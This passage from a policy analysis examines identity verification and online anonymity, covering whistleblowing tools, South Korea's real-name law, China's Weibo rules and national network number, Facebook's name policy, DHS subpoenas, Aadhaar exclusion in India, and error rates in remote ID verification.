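| StealthNote | The user has a Google account at the company | The company must use Google; the host can remove messages |
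| Network check | The user is on the company's network | Visitors may be on it too |
| LinkedIn check | LinkedIn has verified a work email | The user needs a LinkedIn account with a verified work email |
| Grocery-list email | The user can send email from the company | The employer's mail server may keep a copy |

These tools prove employment or something close to it, but not access to a particular memo. A large company's staff is a good anonymity set, but most employees know nothing about the matter being leaked.

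ASML and Psst have also addressed the fear of being the first to report. In their prototype, a whistleblower encrypts a report and labels it with the company and the type of problem. Several independent servers hold fragments of the report and release them to the recipient only when enough matching reports have arrived. This works well for widespread misconduct, but if only one person knows about a fraud, the report may never be released.

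### How often anonymous reports hold up

Most figures on anonymous reporting come from companies that sell whistleblowing systems and so have an interest in showing that anonymous channels are popular and useful. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest dataset, covering 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), a smaller competitor, gives 56% for its own cases. Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler expects anonymous reporting to keep growing because of job insecurity and fear of retaliation, but NAVEX's median has stayed between 54% and 56% since 2022.

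The 55% is also the figure for a typical organisation, not the share of all reports that are anonymous. NAVEX gives the anonymous share for each of 24 types of report, and weighting these by how common each type is gives an overall share of about 28%. This is lower partly because larger organisations, which receive more reports, tend to have lower rates of anonymity.

In the median organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated, at least in part, 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. Some of this gap probably arises because anonymous and named reports tend to concern different issues. Only 8% of data privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 74% of data privacy cases. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous and investigators substantiated 32% of cases. But the figures may understate the gap, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators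 closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, since investigators may have no one to question. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters came back to follow up.

The employers also decided for themselves which reports were substantiated, a particular problem when a report accuses management. They upheld only 16% of retaliation complaints. But an employer can check a report against its own records. A newspaper usually can't see those records, so it would probably confirm a smaller share of the anonymous leaks it receives, even if the same share were true.

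## Real-name rules in South Korea, China and on Facebook

A website with millions of comments can't check most of what people post, so some governments and platforms have tried to make commenters identifiable. The argument is that this makes people accountable, so they should lie and bully less, and their victims should find it easier to get redress. Osofsky and Gage (2015), in *Community Support FYI*, defended Facebook's policy on these grounds, adding that real names make it harder to harass or scam people anonymously.

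Some "real-name" rules let people hide their names from readers. In South Korea and China, commenters could keep using nicknames as long as someone had checked who they were. Facebook wanted profiles to show the name that friends and family used.

### South Korea's law of 2007

South Korea's legislature acted after several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous users exposed and attacked private individuals. In one, a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, and within days strangers had published her identity and her past.

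The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1* (2012), the ruling that ended the system, describes how it worked. At first it covered portals and video or other user-content sites with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, left out blogs, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private. A site that ignored an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won.

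Sites could check users by fax or face to face, but few did. Most relied on credit rating agencies, which verified a commenter's name and resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen. The site then had to keep the identity record until six months after the comment was deleted. If nobody deleted the comment, the site might have to keep the record forever.

Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident number couldn't pass this check, even if they had no wish to be anonymous, because the checking companies used that number. The court found that the system in effect took away their freedom of expression on these sites entirely.

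### What happened to swearing and participation

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two forums subject to the law. One was a politics forum on a large portal that showed nicknames. The other, on a newspaper's website, already showed real names, so the law should have made little difference there. Cho and Kim counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect in July 2007, and did the same for the previous summer.

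| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Portal (nicknames), 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal (nicknames), 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper (real names), 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper (real names), 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal, swearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points after the law, whereas it had risen by 0.7 points a year earlier. The fall lasted, with the share going from 5.58% in the six months before the law to 3.26% in the six months after. This is the best evidence for the law, but it isn't very strong. Swearing on the newspaper forum fell by 1.7 points in the summer of 2006, when there was no such law, so changes of this size can happen for other reasons.

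It's also unclear whether the law made anyone more polite. Of the 199 portal users who swore in the month before the law took effect, 32% swore again in the month after. The equivalent figure for 2006 was 30%. The heaviest posters as a group accounted for over half of the fall in swearing, but in the analysis of individuals, heavy posters who had sworn before were more likely to swear again. These results could both be true if the mix of people posting had changed.

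Cho and Kim found no lasting loss of participation. Daily posts on the portal fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, but the number of people posting hardly changed, and over six months both numbers rose sharply. That period included a presidential election campaign, so it is a poor test of the law's effect. But of the people who posted on the portal in the month before the law, 31% posted in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. On the newspaper forum, where names were already public, the share rose from 43% to 54%. Some people who depended on a nickname may have left, though the study can't show why anyone stopped.

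The law changed less than it sounds, because most large Korean sites already verified identity at sign-up and existing users didn't have to do anything new. The study may mostly have measured the effect of reminding people that they could be traced. The effects in both directions might be larger in a country where people had been truly anonymous before such a law.

The regulator's own research was less favourable than Cho and Kim's and, according to the court, gave no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had diminished significantly. Swear words are much easier to count than defamatory claims, and a list of 34 words wouldn't catch politely worded libel.

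### The SK Communications breach and the 2012 ruling

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. A user could change a stolen password, but not normally a resident number. Korean companies had commercial reasons to collect these numbers too, so the law wasn't solely to blame, but it did require sites to hold identity records that they might otherwise have deleted. (Companies that check ages have since had breaches of their own.)

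Three people challenged the law after being unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. Media Today, an online newspaper that had to enforce the law, also challenged it. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down on 23 August 2012.

The judges accepted that the law had a legitimate aim and held that it was not prior censorship, since it applied regardless of a comment's content. But they thought the state could pursue that aim in less intrusive ways. Police could usually trace an offender through an IP address, and sites could take down or temporarily block unlawful posts. Someone determined to hide could avoid being traced by using another person's computer, but the real-name system had the same weakness, since he could use another person's name and number.

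The court weighed the law's public benefit against the harm to the many law-abiding users who might stay silent because they weren't sure what was forbidden. It stressed that anonymity lets people without social or political power criticise the majority and the state. It also noted that user data could be leaked or misused, including when police asked sites for it. The public benefit looked small by comparison, because Koreans could move to foreign websites or to social networks that the law didn't cover.

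This last argument depends on other countries having no similar rules. If many adopted them, users would have fewer places to go to avoid a real-name law. The court's points about silence and leaked records would still apply, probably with more force.

South Korea has kept some identity checks. In its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the Constitutional Court struck down a separate requirement for news sites to verify the identities of people who posted about parties or candidates. But a year later it voted five to four to uphold checks on the message boards of public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution*.

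### Registration on Weibo

China phased in a rule requiring microblog users to register their identities, and Sina Weibo, the largest service, applied it generally from 16 March 2012. Users had to supply an identity number or something linked to one, such as a mobile phone number. They could still post under a nickname, but people who didn't register could only read posts.

In February 2012, Sina's chief executive said that more than 40% of new users had failed the identity check, according to GISWatch. That figure includes both fake accounts and real people whom the system wrongly refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *Weibos* reports that new sign-ups fell from 20 million a month in 2011 to 3 million in January 2012. This fall doesn't show how many real people were excluded either, because many earlier accounts were "zombies" created to inflate follower counts.

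Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, followed 166,725 users with at least 1,000 followers for 99 days before the deadline and 99 days after it. The total number of posts didn't fall significantly, but 34% of these users posted nothing in the second period. The odds of stopping were about twice as high for users who gave a location in mainland China as for those who gave one in Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macau or elsewhere, where the rule didn't apply.

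The researchers then matched 3,000 people who had stopped with 3,000 similar people who had continued, and compared their posts from before the deadline. Those who stopped had used many political terms more often. "Two meetings", the name for China's annual political sessions, was 5.7 times as common, and the name of Wang Lijun, a police chief at the centre of a scandal, was 4.9 times as common. Fu and colleagues suspect that registration silenced some political writers even though total activity held up.

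That's plausible, but the same list of terms includes Valentine's Day, Women's Day and White Day, which, like the two meetings, fall in the month or so before 16 March. The people who stopped may simply have posted more during those weeks. The authorities also removed the politician Bo Xilai from his post on 15 March, the day before the deadline, and probably tightened censorship because of it.

Requiring a phone number to register has since shut out many people abroad. GreatFire's *China's New Effort to Achieve Cyber Sovereignty* summarises a report by Sam Ju, who found that roughly 75% of Chinese-developed social media apps require overseas users to be identifiable, and that some accept phone numbers only from certain countries. He estimates that such barriers prevented 14.1 million downloads between 2015 and 2023. An emigrant who is refused an account on a Chinese messaging app can lose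 the easiest way to talk to family who use it.

### Location labels

A label can change what people post even if it doesn't contain a name. On 28 April 2022, Weibo suddenly began showing the province of every domestic user and the country of every overseas user beside their posts and comments. Officials had said such labels would curb misinformation and foreign interference.

*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses comments on posts by 165 prominent government and media accounts. Yang and Xu had been recording the comment sections every five minutes, so they captured many comments before censors removed them. Location disclosure didn't deter overseas users, whose comments on international stories briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post and then returned to normal.

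Commenting changed most on posts about a particular province, where domestic comments on the first page fell from an average of 8.21 per post to 0.42. Comments from people in other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 and stayed low. The share of critical comments also fell, because outsiders had written a disproportionate number of them. Replies insulting people for where they came from increased sharply.

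Yang and Xu think people feared abuse from other users more than punishment by the state. If they had feared the state, they should have been most careful when commenting about their own province, where local officials could reach them. This argument is weaker than it looks. Comments from people inside the province also fell by over 90% at first, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, almost the same proportion as for outsiders, though unlike outsiders, the locals soon came back. The drop was also so sudden that few people could have received hostile replies before they stopped commenting, though they may have expected them.

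Either way, criticism of local government fell without officials deleting anything. A national problem with hospital closures, for example, is harder to see if people are only comfortable complaining about their own province.

### A network number issued by the police

Chinese platforms' stores of personal data have proved as vulnerable as South Korea's. In 2020, hackers obtained the details of more than 500 million people through Weibo, according to the China Media Project. The government has responded with a national network number. The Ministry of Public Security (2025) published the rules for it, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (Management Measures for the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service), which took effect on 15 July 2025.

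Suppose a woman called Lin wants to open an account on a social network that takes part.

1. She enrols through the ministry's app. The draft rules involved an identity card and facial recognition, according to the rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025).
2. The app gives her a string of letters and digits that corresponds to her identity but doesn't contain it in readable form.
3. She presents this number to the social network, and the ministry's system checks it.
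4. If the law requires the network only to verify her, and not to keep her identity details, the system sends back nothing but the result.

The social network can't leak a name it never received, and its staff can't look Lin up out of curiosity. That is an improvement over giving an identity card number to dozens of companies. But the ministry issued the number, so it knows whose it is, and because its system answers the network's request, it can also know where she opened an account. Lin is pseudonymous to her readers and the platform, but not to the police, who previously would have had to ask the platform who she was.

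Under the rules, the ministry's system may collect only the data it needs for authentication and may not use it for other purposes without the person's separate consent. But other laws or regulations can override this restriction, and the system doesn't have to tell people how it handles their data if the law requires secrecy. The ministry and the internet regulator both run the service and punish violations, so a dissident would have no independent authority to complain to. The rules also don't require the unlinkability that personhood credentials are meant to provide.

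Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote when the draft came out that its real purpose was "to control people's behavior on the Internet". Her post later disappeared. One worry is that the state could cut someone off from many services at once by blocking a single number, instead of having to get each platform to act, as it did under the older system.

For now, the number is voluntary, and platforms must give the same service to people who verify themselves in other ways. The China Media Project says 6 million people had applied by May 2025, out of more than a billion internet users. It doubts that the scheme will stay voluntary, because state television has presented enrolment as expected. If it became compulsory, people without an accepted document could be excluded. The list of accepted documents covers Chinese citizens settled abroad, whose Korean counterparts were shut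 out in 2007, and residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Among non-citizens, only permanent residents qualify, according to Nationality For All, which works on statelessness.

Other governments have adopted or proposed rules that let users hide their names from readers but not from the authorities. A Vietnamese decree in force since late December 2024 allows only accounts verified with a phone number or national identity number to post or comment on social networks. In January 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed linking every social media account in the European Union to a digital identity wallet. Users could keep their nicknames, but the authorities would be able to find them if they committed a crime.

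### How Facebook enforced its policy

Facebook relied on users to report fake names rather than asking for proof of identity when someone opened an account. The procedure, as the Nameless Coalition's *Open letter* (2015) describes it, was easy to abuse because anyone could report any number of accounts without giving evidence. Reported users then had ten days to send identification. Those who missed the deadline lost access to their accounts, including their messages and photographs, and had no right to appeal.

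In September 2014 one person reported several hundred drag performers' accounts. Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, apologised on 1 October and promised to let performers use their stage names (Fortune, 2014). According to HumanIPO's *Facebook apologizes to the gay community over real name policy*, he said staff hadn't noticed because the company was handling several hundred thousand reports of fake names every week, 99% of which concerned "bad actors doing bad things", such as impersonation and scams.

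If that figure was right, the policy caught a great many people who were doing harm, but several thousand reports a week concerned people who weren't. Users with unusual names and users with enemies would have been overrepresented among them, because they are the most likely to be reported.

Facebook had questioned Native Americans' genuine names since at least 2009, according to *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts*, for which Colorlines spoke to 42 Native users. A white supremacist group boasted of getting one prominent Native user removed. These people were using their real names, so theirs were clear cases of false rejection.

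The reports were an easy way to silence dissidents. According to EFF, government supporters in Vietnam organised mass reporting of political activists. Associations Now (2015) quotes an account of Vietnamese writers whom Facebook barred from using their pen names. Activists in this position could either lose their audience or send Facebook their identity documents, often by unencrypted email.

When Facebook asked for documents to check whether an account was genuine, sending them could leave the user worse off. Access Now's *Nameless Coalition calls on Facebook to change its real name policy* reports that Facebook changed some people's public profile names to match their documents without warning them or asking for consent. EFF describes survivors of domestic violence whose restored accounts showed their legal names, which allowed their abusers to find them.

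The Nameless Coalition, which included Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union and dozens of other groups, asked Facebook to scrap its real-name policy, or at least to allow pseudonyms for people in danger and create a proper appeals process. In December 2015 Facebook began testing a form that made people explain why they were reporting a name, and another that let the person reported describe special circumstances. The tests ran only in the United States at first. Facebook had already started to accept more kinds of documents and to give people seven days of access to their accounts while they proved their names.

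These changes made malicious reporting take more work and gave wrongly reported people a better chance. But Osofsky and Gage said the requirement to use a known name "is not changing". A drag performer whose friends knew her by a stage name could meet it, but an activist who used a pen name to hide from people who knew her still needed Facebook's staff to make an exception.

### Subpoenas for the names of critics

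Governments can use account records against critics even where no real-name law exists. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval. It sought the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that criticise or track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Some companies complied, while others warned the users and gave them 10 to 14 days to go to court, as reported in The Daily Beast's *DHS Orders Tech Giants to Unmask Anti-ICE Accounts*.

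Administrative subpoenas to tech companies aren't new. EFF's *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026) records nearly 500 from ICE to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, though these weren't necessarily all about critics. More users are now challenging them in court. In a California case listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*, an anonymous user's lawyers told the court they knew of five such challenges in recent months.

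Federal prosecutors have also used grand juries, which work in secret. In November 2026, four anonymous users brought a class action over subpoenas sent to Bluesky, X and Meta. The ACLU, which represents them, calls the inquiry retaliation for political speech (*Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online*, 2026). It has identified at least 35 subpoenas (Sellers, *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics*, 2026) and says that prosecutors wanted the information for ICE investigators (Buchanan, *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics*, 2026). The court hasn't yet decided whether the investigation is lawful.

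How much these subpoenas can reveal depends on what information the platform has. A careful user may have given Bluesky only an email address that she uses for nothing else. Investigators might still trace her through her internet connection, but that takes more work and may fail. If the platform had checked her passport and kept a copy, a single subpoena would be enough to identify her. The notice that some companies give users would also be less useful under a system like China's, because the government wouldn't need to ask the company.

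### Whether real names improve behaviour

Some evidence beyond Cho and Kim's study supports the accountability argument. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese platforms for investors that introduced identity checks at different times. Information quality improved significantly on the first platform to introduce them, compared with the other. Investment forums are a favourable case for the argument, because people can make money by spreading false rumours about shares, and the risk of being traced directly deters them. The deterrent may be weaker for someone who insults a stranger in anger without thinking about the consequences.

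The evidence is weaker for ordinary conversation. MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* concludes from three decades of experiments that removing anonymity doesn't consistently improve online behavior and could increase discrimination and harassment. On Weibo, for example, users abused each other over the identifying information in the labels.

Attaching consequences to a lasting pseudonym may create some accountability. In March 2020, Naver, South Korea's largest portal, made each commenter's past comments public. Comments that broke its rules fell by 63% in the first half of the year, while the number of people commenting rose by 8%, according to Asia Economy's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. Naver credited the comment histories with reducing abuse at the source. But it had also introduced identity verification, a blocking feature and better filtering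 software, so the figures don't show how much the histories achieved alone.

I think the evidence supports requiring a traceable identity in narrow settings where people can profit by lying and the victims lose money, such as share tips, but not from everyone who wants to comment on the news. In a 2025 South Korean survey about abuse on anonymous apps, reported in Asia Economy's *Anti-Corruption Commission*, 29.4% of respondents still wanted at least a minimal form of identity verification, thirteen years after the court had struck down the old real-name rule.

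## Aadhaar in India and the people whom identity checks reject

South Korea's comment law shut out foreigners who had no resident registration number. India has gone further than any other large country towards giving everyone an identity number. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) reports that by July 2024 India had issued 1.38 billion numbers under Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, enough for over 96% of the population. Some of the holders had died, so actual coverage was a little lower. Indians need Aadhaar for government benefits and, in most cases, for banking and healthcare.

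The best-documented failures involve subsidised food. A ration shop's identity check has the same parts as an online one, and economists have measured who loses out.

### From enrolment to a bag of rice

Sunita is an invented widow of 62 who lives alone and buys subsidised rice each month.

1. She enrols. An operator photographs her, scans her fingerprints and irises, and copies her name, date of birth, gender and address from her papers. The issuer, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), checks that nobody with the same biometrics has already enrolled and gives her a 12-digit number. She can fail here if she has no papers or can't get to an enrolment centre.
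2. The food department links the number to her ration card. This can go wrong if a clerk mistypes a digit, if the two records spell her name differently, or if nobody tells her that she has to do it.
3. At the shop, she puts a finger on a machine, which sends the scan and her number to UIDAI. UIDAI compares the scan with its records and answers yes or no. Decades of farm work may have worn her fingerprints down, or the machine may have no signal.

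A face check avoids the problem of worn fingerprints, but it needs a working camera, decent light and a connection. A one-time code goes to the phone number on Sunita's Aadhaar record. She may have given up that number years ago, or it may belong to a son who works in another city.

Larger families have an advantage because any member whose Aadhaar number is linked to the ration card can collect the food. If a grandmother's fingerprints don't scan, her grandson can go instead, but Sunita has nobody to send.

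Failure rates also vary by place. The Indian finance ministry's *Economic Survey* for 2016–17 cited estimates ranging from 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh to 49% in the state of Jharkhand.

### How small failure rates multiply

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 households are entitled to rice. Enrolment works for 99% of them, and linking works for 98% of those who enrol. Each month, the shop's machine has a connection 99% of the time, and when it does, the fingerprint check succeeds 97% of the time, counting retries.

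About 970 households get through enrolment and linking (1,000 × 0.99 × 0.98). In any month, each has a 96% chance of collecting its rice (0.99 × 0.97), so about 932 households are served. If failures occur at random, a linked household has about a 61.5% chance (0.9603¹²) of collecting its rice in all 12 months, so only about 597 of the 1,000 households would get their rice every month.

The same people may instead fail each time, because their fingerprints remain worn. In the extreme case, the same households fail every month and no others ever do.

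| Of 1,000 entitled households | Failures strike at random | The same households always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Served in an average month | 932 | 932 |
| Served in all 12 months | 597 | 932 |
| Never served | 30 | 68 |

An official who sees only the monthly figure of 93% can't tell whether about 400 households go short at some point in the year, or whether far fewer do but 68 get nothing at all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, with some people, like Sunita, who often fail the check and many others who occasionally make a wasted trip.

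### The randomised study in Jharkhand

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied what these checks achieved in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. The state government let them randomise when 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, began to require biometric authentication. They assigned 87 to start early and used the other 45 for comparison. They measured leakage, meaning food that goes missing on the way to beneficiaries, by comparing what the government sent to the shops with what households said they had received.

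Requiring a fingerprint did not by itself reduce leakage. A shopkeeper could still give an authenticated customer less rice than he recorded and sell the difference. The average household received about as much as before but spent a little more time and money collecting it. Almost a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began, and the value of the food these households received fell by about 10%.

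Leakage fell in 2017, when the government started using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send. If a shop had received 100 sacks and recorded sales of 80, officials assumed that 20 were left and sent 20 fewer the next month. But many shopkeepers had already sold the surplus illegally, so they had less to hand out. The policy took grain from households as well as from corrupt dealers, and the government suspended it within months.

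Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. They attribute the harm mainly to the way officials managed the transition. That seems fair for the grain deductions, since officials could have written off the missing stock. But the evidence on the deductions is less certain than that on the fingerprint requirement, because it relies partly on comparing periods before and after the change.

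The same researchers also traced ration cards that the state cancelled between 2016 and 2018 and found that roughly nine in ten had belonged to real households. In September 2017, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after officials cancelled her family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her family said she had starved, while the state government blamed malaria.

### The government's case and its savings figures

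Before Aadhaar, one family could hold several ration cards, and a dealer could collect food in the name of someone who had died or never existed. Biometrics make duplicates much harder to create and let migrant workers collect rations in another state, where no shopkeeper knows them. Aadhaar also gave many people who had few papers a document that banks accept. This mattered because a third of people in India had no birth certificate when the scheme began, according to Larkin and DiResta. They also cite a 2019 survey in which about 90% of users were satisfied with Aadhaar.

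In April 2025, the government estimated that paying benefits directly and removing ineligible recipients had saved a total of 3.48 trillion rupees, or roughly $40 billion, with food subsidies making up more than half. Some of this must come from stopping real fraud, but cancelling a card saves the same amount whether it belonged to a fake household or a real one. If most cancelled cards elsewhere also belonged to real households, as they did in Jharkhand, a good part of the savings on those cards is food that entitled people didn't receive.

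### Gas, ration cards and private apps in 2026

India is still adding checks. Since 1 October 2026, households have had to complete a biometric Aadhaar check to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price instead of the market price. IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) reports that the petroleum ministry wants to remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using household gas. People who have already passed the check don't have to repeat it, which avoids the monthly failures in the example above. Others can complete it with the delivery worker's phone, at a distributor's showroom or in an app.

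Nearly 90% of domestic customers had passed the identity check before the rule began, according to Free Press Journal's *LPG Subsidy Rule Changes From October 1*. India has more than 300 million household gas connections, so the remaining tenth is over 30 million. Some will be duplicates or belong to people who don't want the subsidy, but the total doesn't show how many belong to people like Sunita.

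The government also planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October. Holders would have three months to reactivate them through an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026).

Private companies are also using Aadhaar more. In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits but struck down the provision that let private companies demand it. Larkin and DiResta report that the government began giving private companies access to Aadhaar's face recognition in February 2025. UIDAI has since released software that puts the face check inside other organisations' apps. Business Standard's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar face authentication software for banks, fintechs* (2026) lists insurers among the intended users, and IANS's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox*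 (2026) describes built-in tests that distinguish a live person from a fake. The software works on ordinary smartphones, so a person with worn fingerprints who has a smartphone could pass the check at home.

UIDAI now handles about 100 million authentications a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). At the current volume, a 1% failure rate would mean about a million failed checks a day, though many people would succeed on a second try.

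Wider use of Aadhaar also increases the risk to people who have reason to hide. Larkin and DiResta describe an October 2023 leak that put identifying details of about 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar and passport numbers, on the dark web.

### Why people have no documents

Identity documents usually depend on earlier documents. A birth certificate helps a person get an identity card, and the card helps her register her own child's birth. If her parents never registered her birth, perhaps because the office was a day's journey away and charged a fee, she may have to prove decades later where she was born and to whom. Manby (2025) notes in *Statelessness and digital identity* that nationality may also depend on whether a person's parents were married or whether an adoption was recognized, which requires more documents.

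War and disasters destroy papers, and refugees may be unable to ask the government they fled for replacements. People who have documents can still fail a check if the details don't match. Larkin and DiResta report that Nigerians who changed their name or gender in the national identity system found the old details still in their bank records. Pakistan's identity number encodes the sex a person was assigned at birth, even after a legal change, so a transgender woman reveals that sex whenever she shows her number. Correcting a record also costs money. Nigeria's system has locked older people out of their SIM cards until they travelled to a distant centre.

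Aadhaar coverage in India is over 96%, but some groups are much less likely to have it. The 2019 *State of Aadhaar* survey found that 30% of homeless people and 27% of people who identified as third gender didn't have it.

### When registration leaves a stateless person worse off

A stateless person is someone whom no country considers its national under its own law. Manby points out that most stateless people live in the country where they were born. Its government may still treat them as irregular migrants, either because they can't prove the facts that would entitle them to nationality or because the law doesn't entitle them to it. Groups perceived as foreign are most at risk.

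Development agencies often judge an identity system by how many people it includes. Manby argues that this is the wrong measure, because a place in a register doesn't settle a person's nationality and can make her situation worse. She distinguishes three ways to give undocumented people access to services:

- Each service issues its own card, as a health clinic might do for anyone who uses it. This leaves nationality out of it, but people have to register again and again.
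- The state registers everyone who lives in the country without asking about nationality. This was the original idea of Aadhaar, which is open to residents and is not legal proof of citizenship. But once registration brings benefits, officials and the public soon treat it as a sign of citizenship anyway.
- The state records each person's nationality or immigration status. Most countries with a national register do this, so everything depends on what the official writes down.

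A wrong entry can be very hard to undo. In north-eastern Kenya, some undocumented citizens registered as refugees during droughts to get food aid, which put them on record as foreigners. When they later applied for national identity cards, the authorities found their fingerprints in the refugee database and refused their applications.

In 2019, about 2.7 million people in the Indian state of Assam gave their biometrics while trying to prove their citizenship. The authorities then froze the data, and many of these people, including some whose citizenship claims had succeeded, couldn't get Aadhaar until at least 2024. They would have been better off if they had already enrolled in Aadhaar or had never been asked to prove their citizenship.

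These cases don't show that registration is usually harmful, and Manby accepts that including refugees in national systems can have a powerful positive effect. But refugees have a recognised status, while very few countries have a procedure for recognising stateless people and giving them comparable protection. Even in those countries, recognition as stateless can become a second-class status that children inherit unless it leads to nationality. Registering people without giving them rights may mainly help the state find them.

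### When a selfie doesn't match the document

People who have identity documents may still fail an online check. Many banks and public agencies ask users to photograph a document and then take a selfie. Software tests whether the document looks genuine, whether the selfie shows a live person and whether the two faces match. The software's maker sets the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people, and AI-made documents and faces push companies towards stricter thresholds.

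The United States General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, and university researchers ran the best public test of remote identity verification products. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who tried five commercial products on their own phones. The paper uses animal names for the products to keep the vendors anonymous.

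| Product | Share of genuine people rejected | Differences between groups beyond the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black participants and people with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

All of these people were who they claimed to be, yet even the best product rejected one in ten of them. Equal treatment isn't enough, since Hedgehog rejected more than half of people overall, at about the same rate in every group. None of the products showed a significant difference by age or gender.

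"None" in the last column also doesn't mean that the groups had identical results. The researchers first calculated how much the groups' rates could differ by chance, which was 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points either way, depending on the product. Small groups make these margins wider, and only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin, those who chose shades 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale. For three other products, this group's rejection rate was close to the upper limit, so the study may have missed real differences.

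The study left out people who gave up partway through. They were probably less comfortable with the technology, so the true rates could be higher, though real applicants can often take a better picture and try again. The study didn't separate the causes of rejection, so glare on a licence counts the same as a failed face match. It also didn't measure how many impostors each product caught, so it can't show whether products with more false rejections were more secure.

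In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidelines that limit errors in face matching. *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, summarises the limits. At the identity level that most government services require, face-matching software must wrongly reject genuine people less than 5% of the time, and no demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If the overall rate is 4%, for example, no group's rate may exceed 5%.

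That would rule out large racial gaps in the matching step. But the GSA test covered the whole process, including photographing the document and proving that the selfie was live. A product could satisfy NIST's limit on face matching and still reject over 10% of honest users for other reasons. (Software that estimates age from a face makes different errors, which matter for age checks.)

Fatima and colleagues argue that remote checks are more convenient than visiting an office and less open to fraud than asking for a name, birth date and social security number. They suggest checking documents against official records, such as those of driving licence agencies, where possible. This could help someone whose licence photographs badly, but not someone who has no licence.

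### What helps people who fail a check

The evidence is strongest for manual fallback. In an earlier randomised study, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar examined biometric smartcards for work payments and pensions across 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, home to 19 million people. The government kept paying people who had no card. Leakage in the work programme fell by about 41%, and access didn't decline. The trial didn't test fallback separately, so other differences between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand may explain part of the contrast in their results. Still, it shows that biometrics can reduce corruption without requiring a biometric match for every payment.

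Suppose the shop in the illustrative example has a paper register that lets it serve households after nine out of ten failed checks. If failures are random, the number of households served in all 12 months rises from 597 to 925. However, a dishonest shopkeeper can record manual sales that never took place. Inspectors can look for shops with unusually many manual sales, and a second official could countersign each one. The register also doesn't help the 30 households that never enrolled or linked their number, unless the shop accepts the ration card alone.

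Aadhaar allowed people without identity documents to enroll if an approved "introducer" vouched for them. By April 2015, only about 219,000 of 835 million people (0.03%) had enrolled this way, according to the government's reply to a freedom of information request. Such low use offers little evidence about whether vouching works. It may mean that most people had some document, or that few knew introducers existed. Vouching could also endanger a dissident, because it adds another person who knows who she is.

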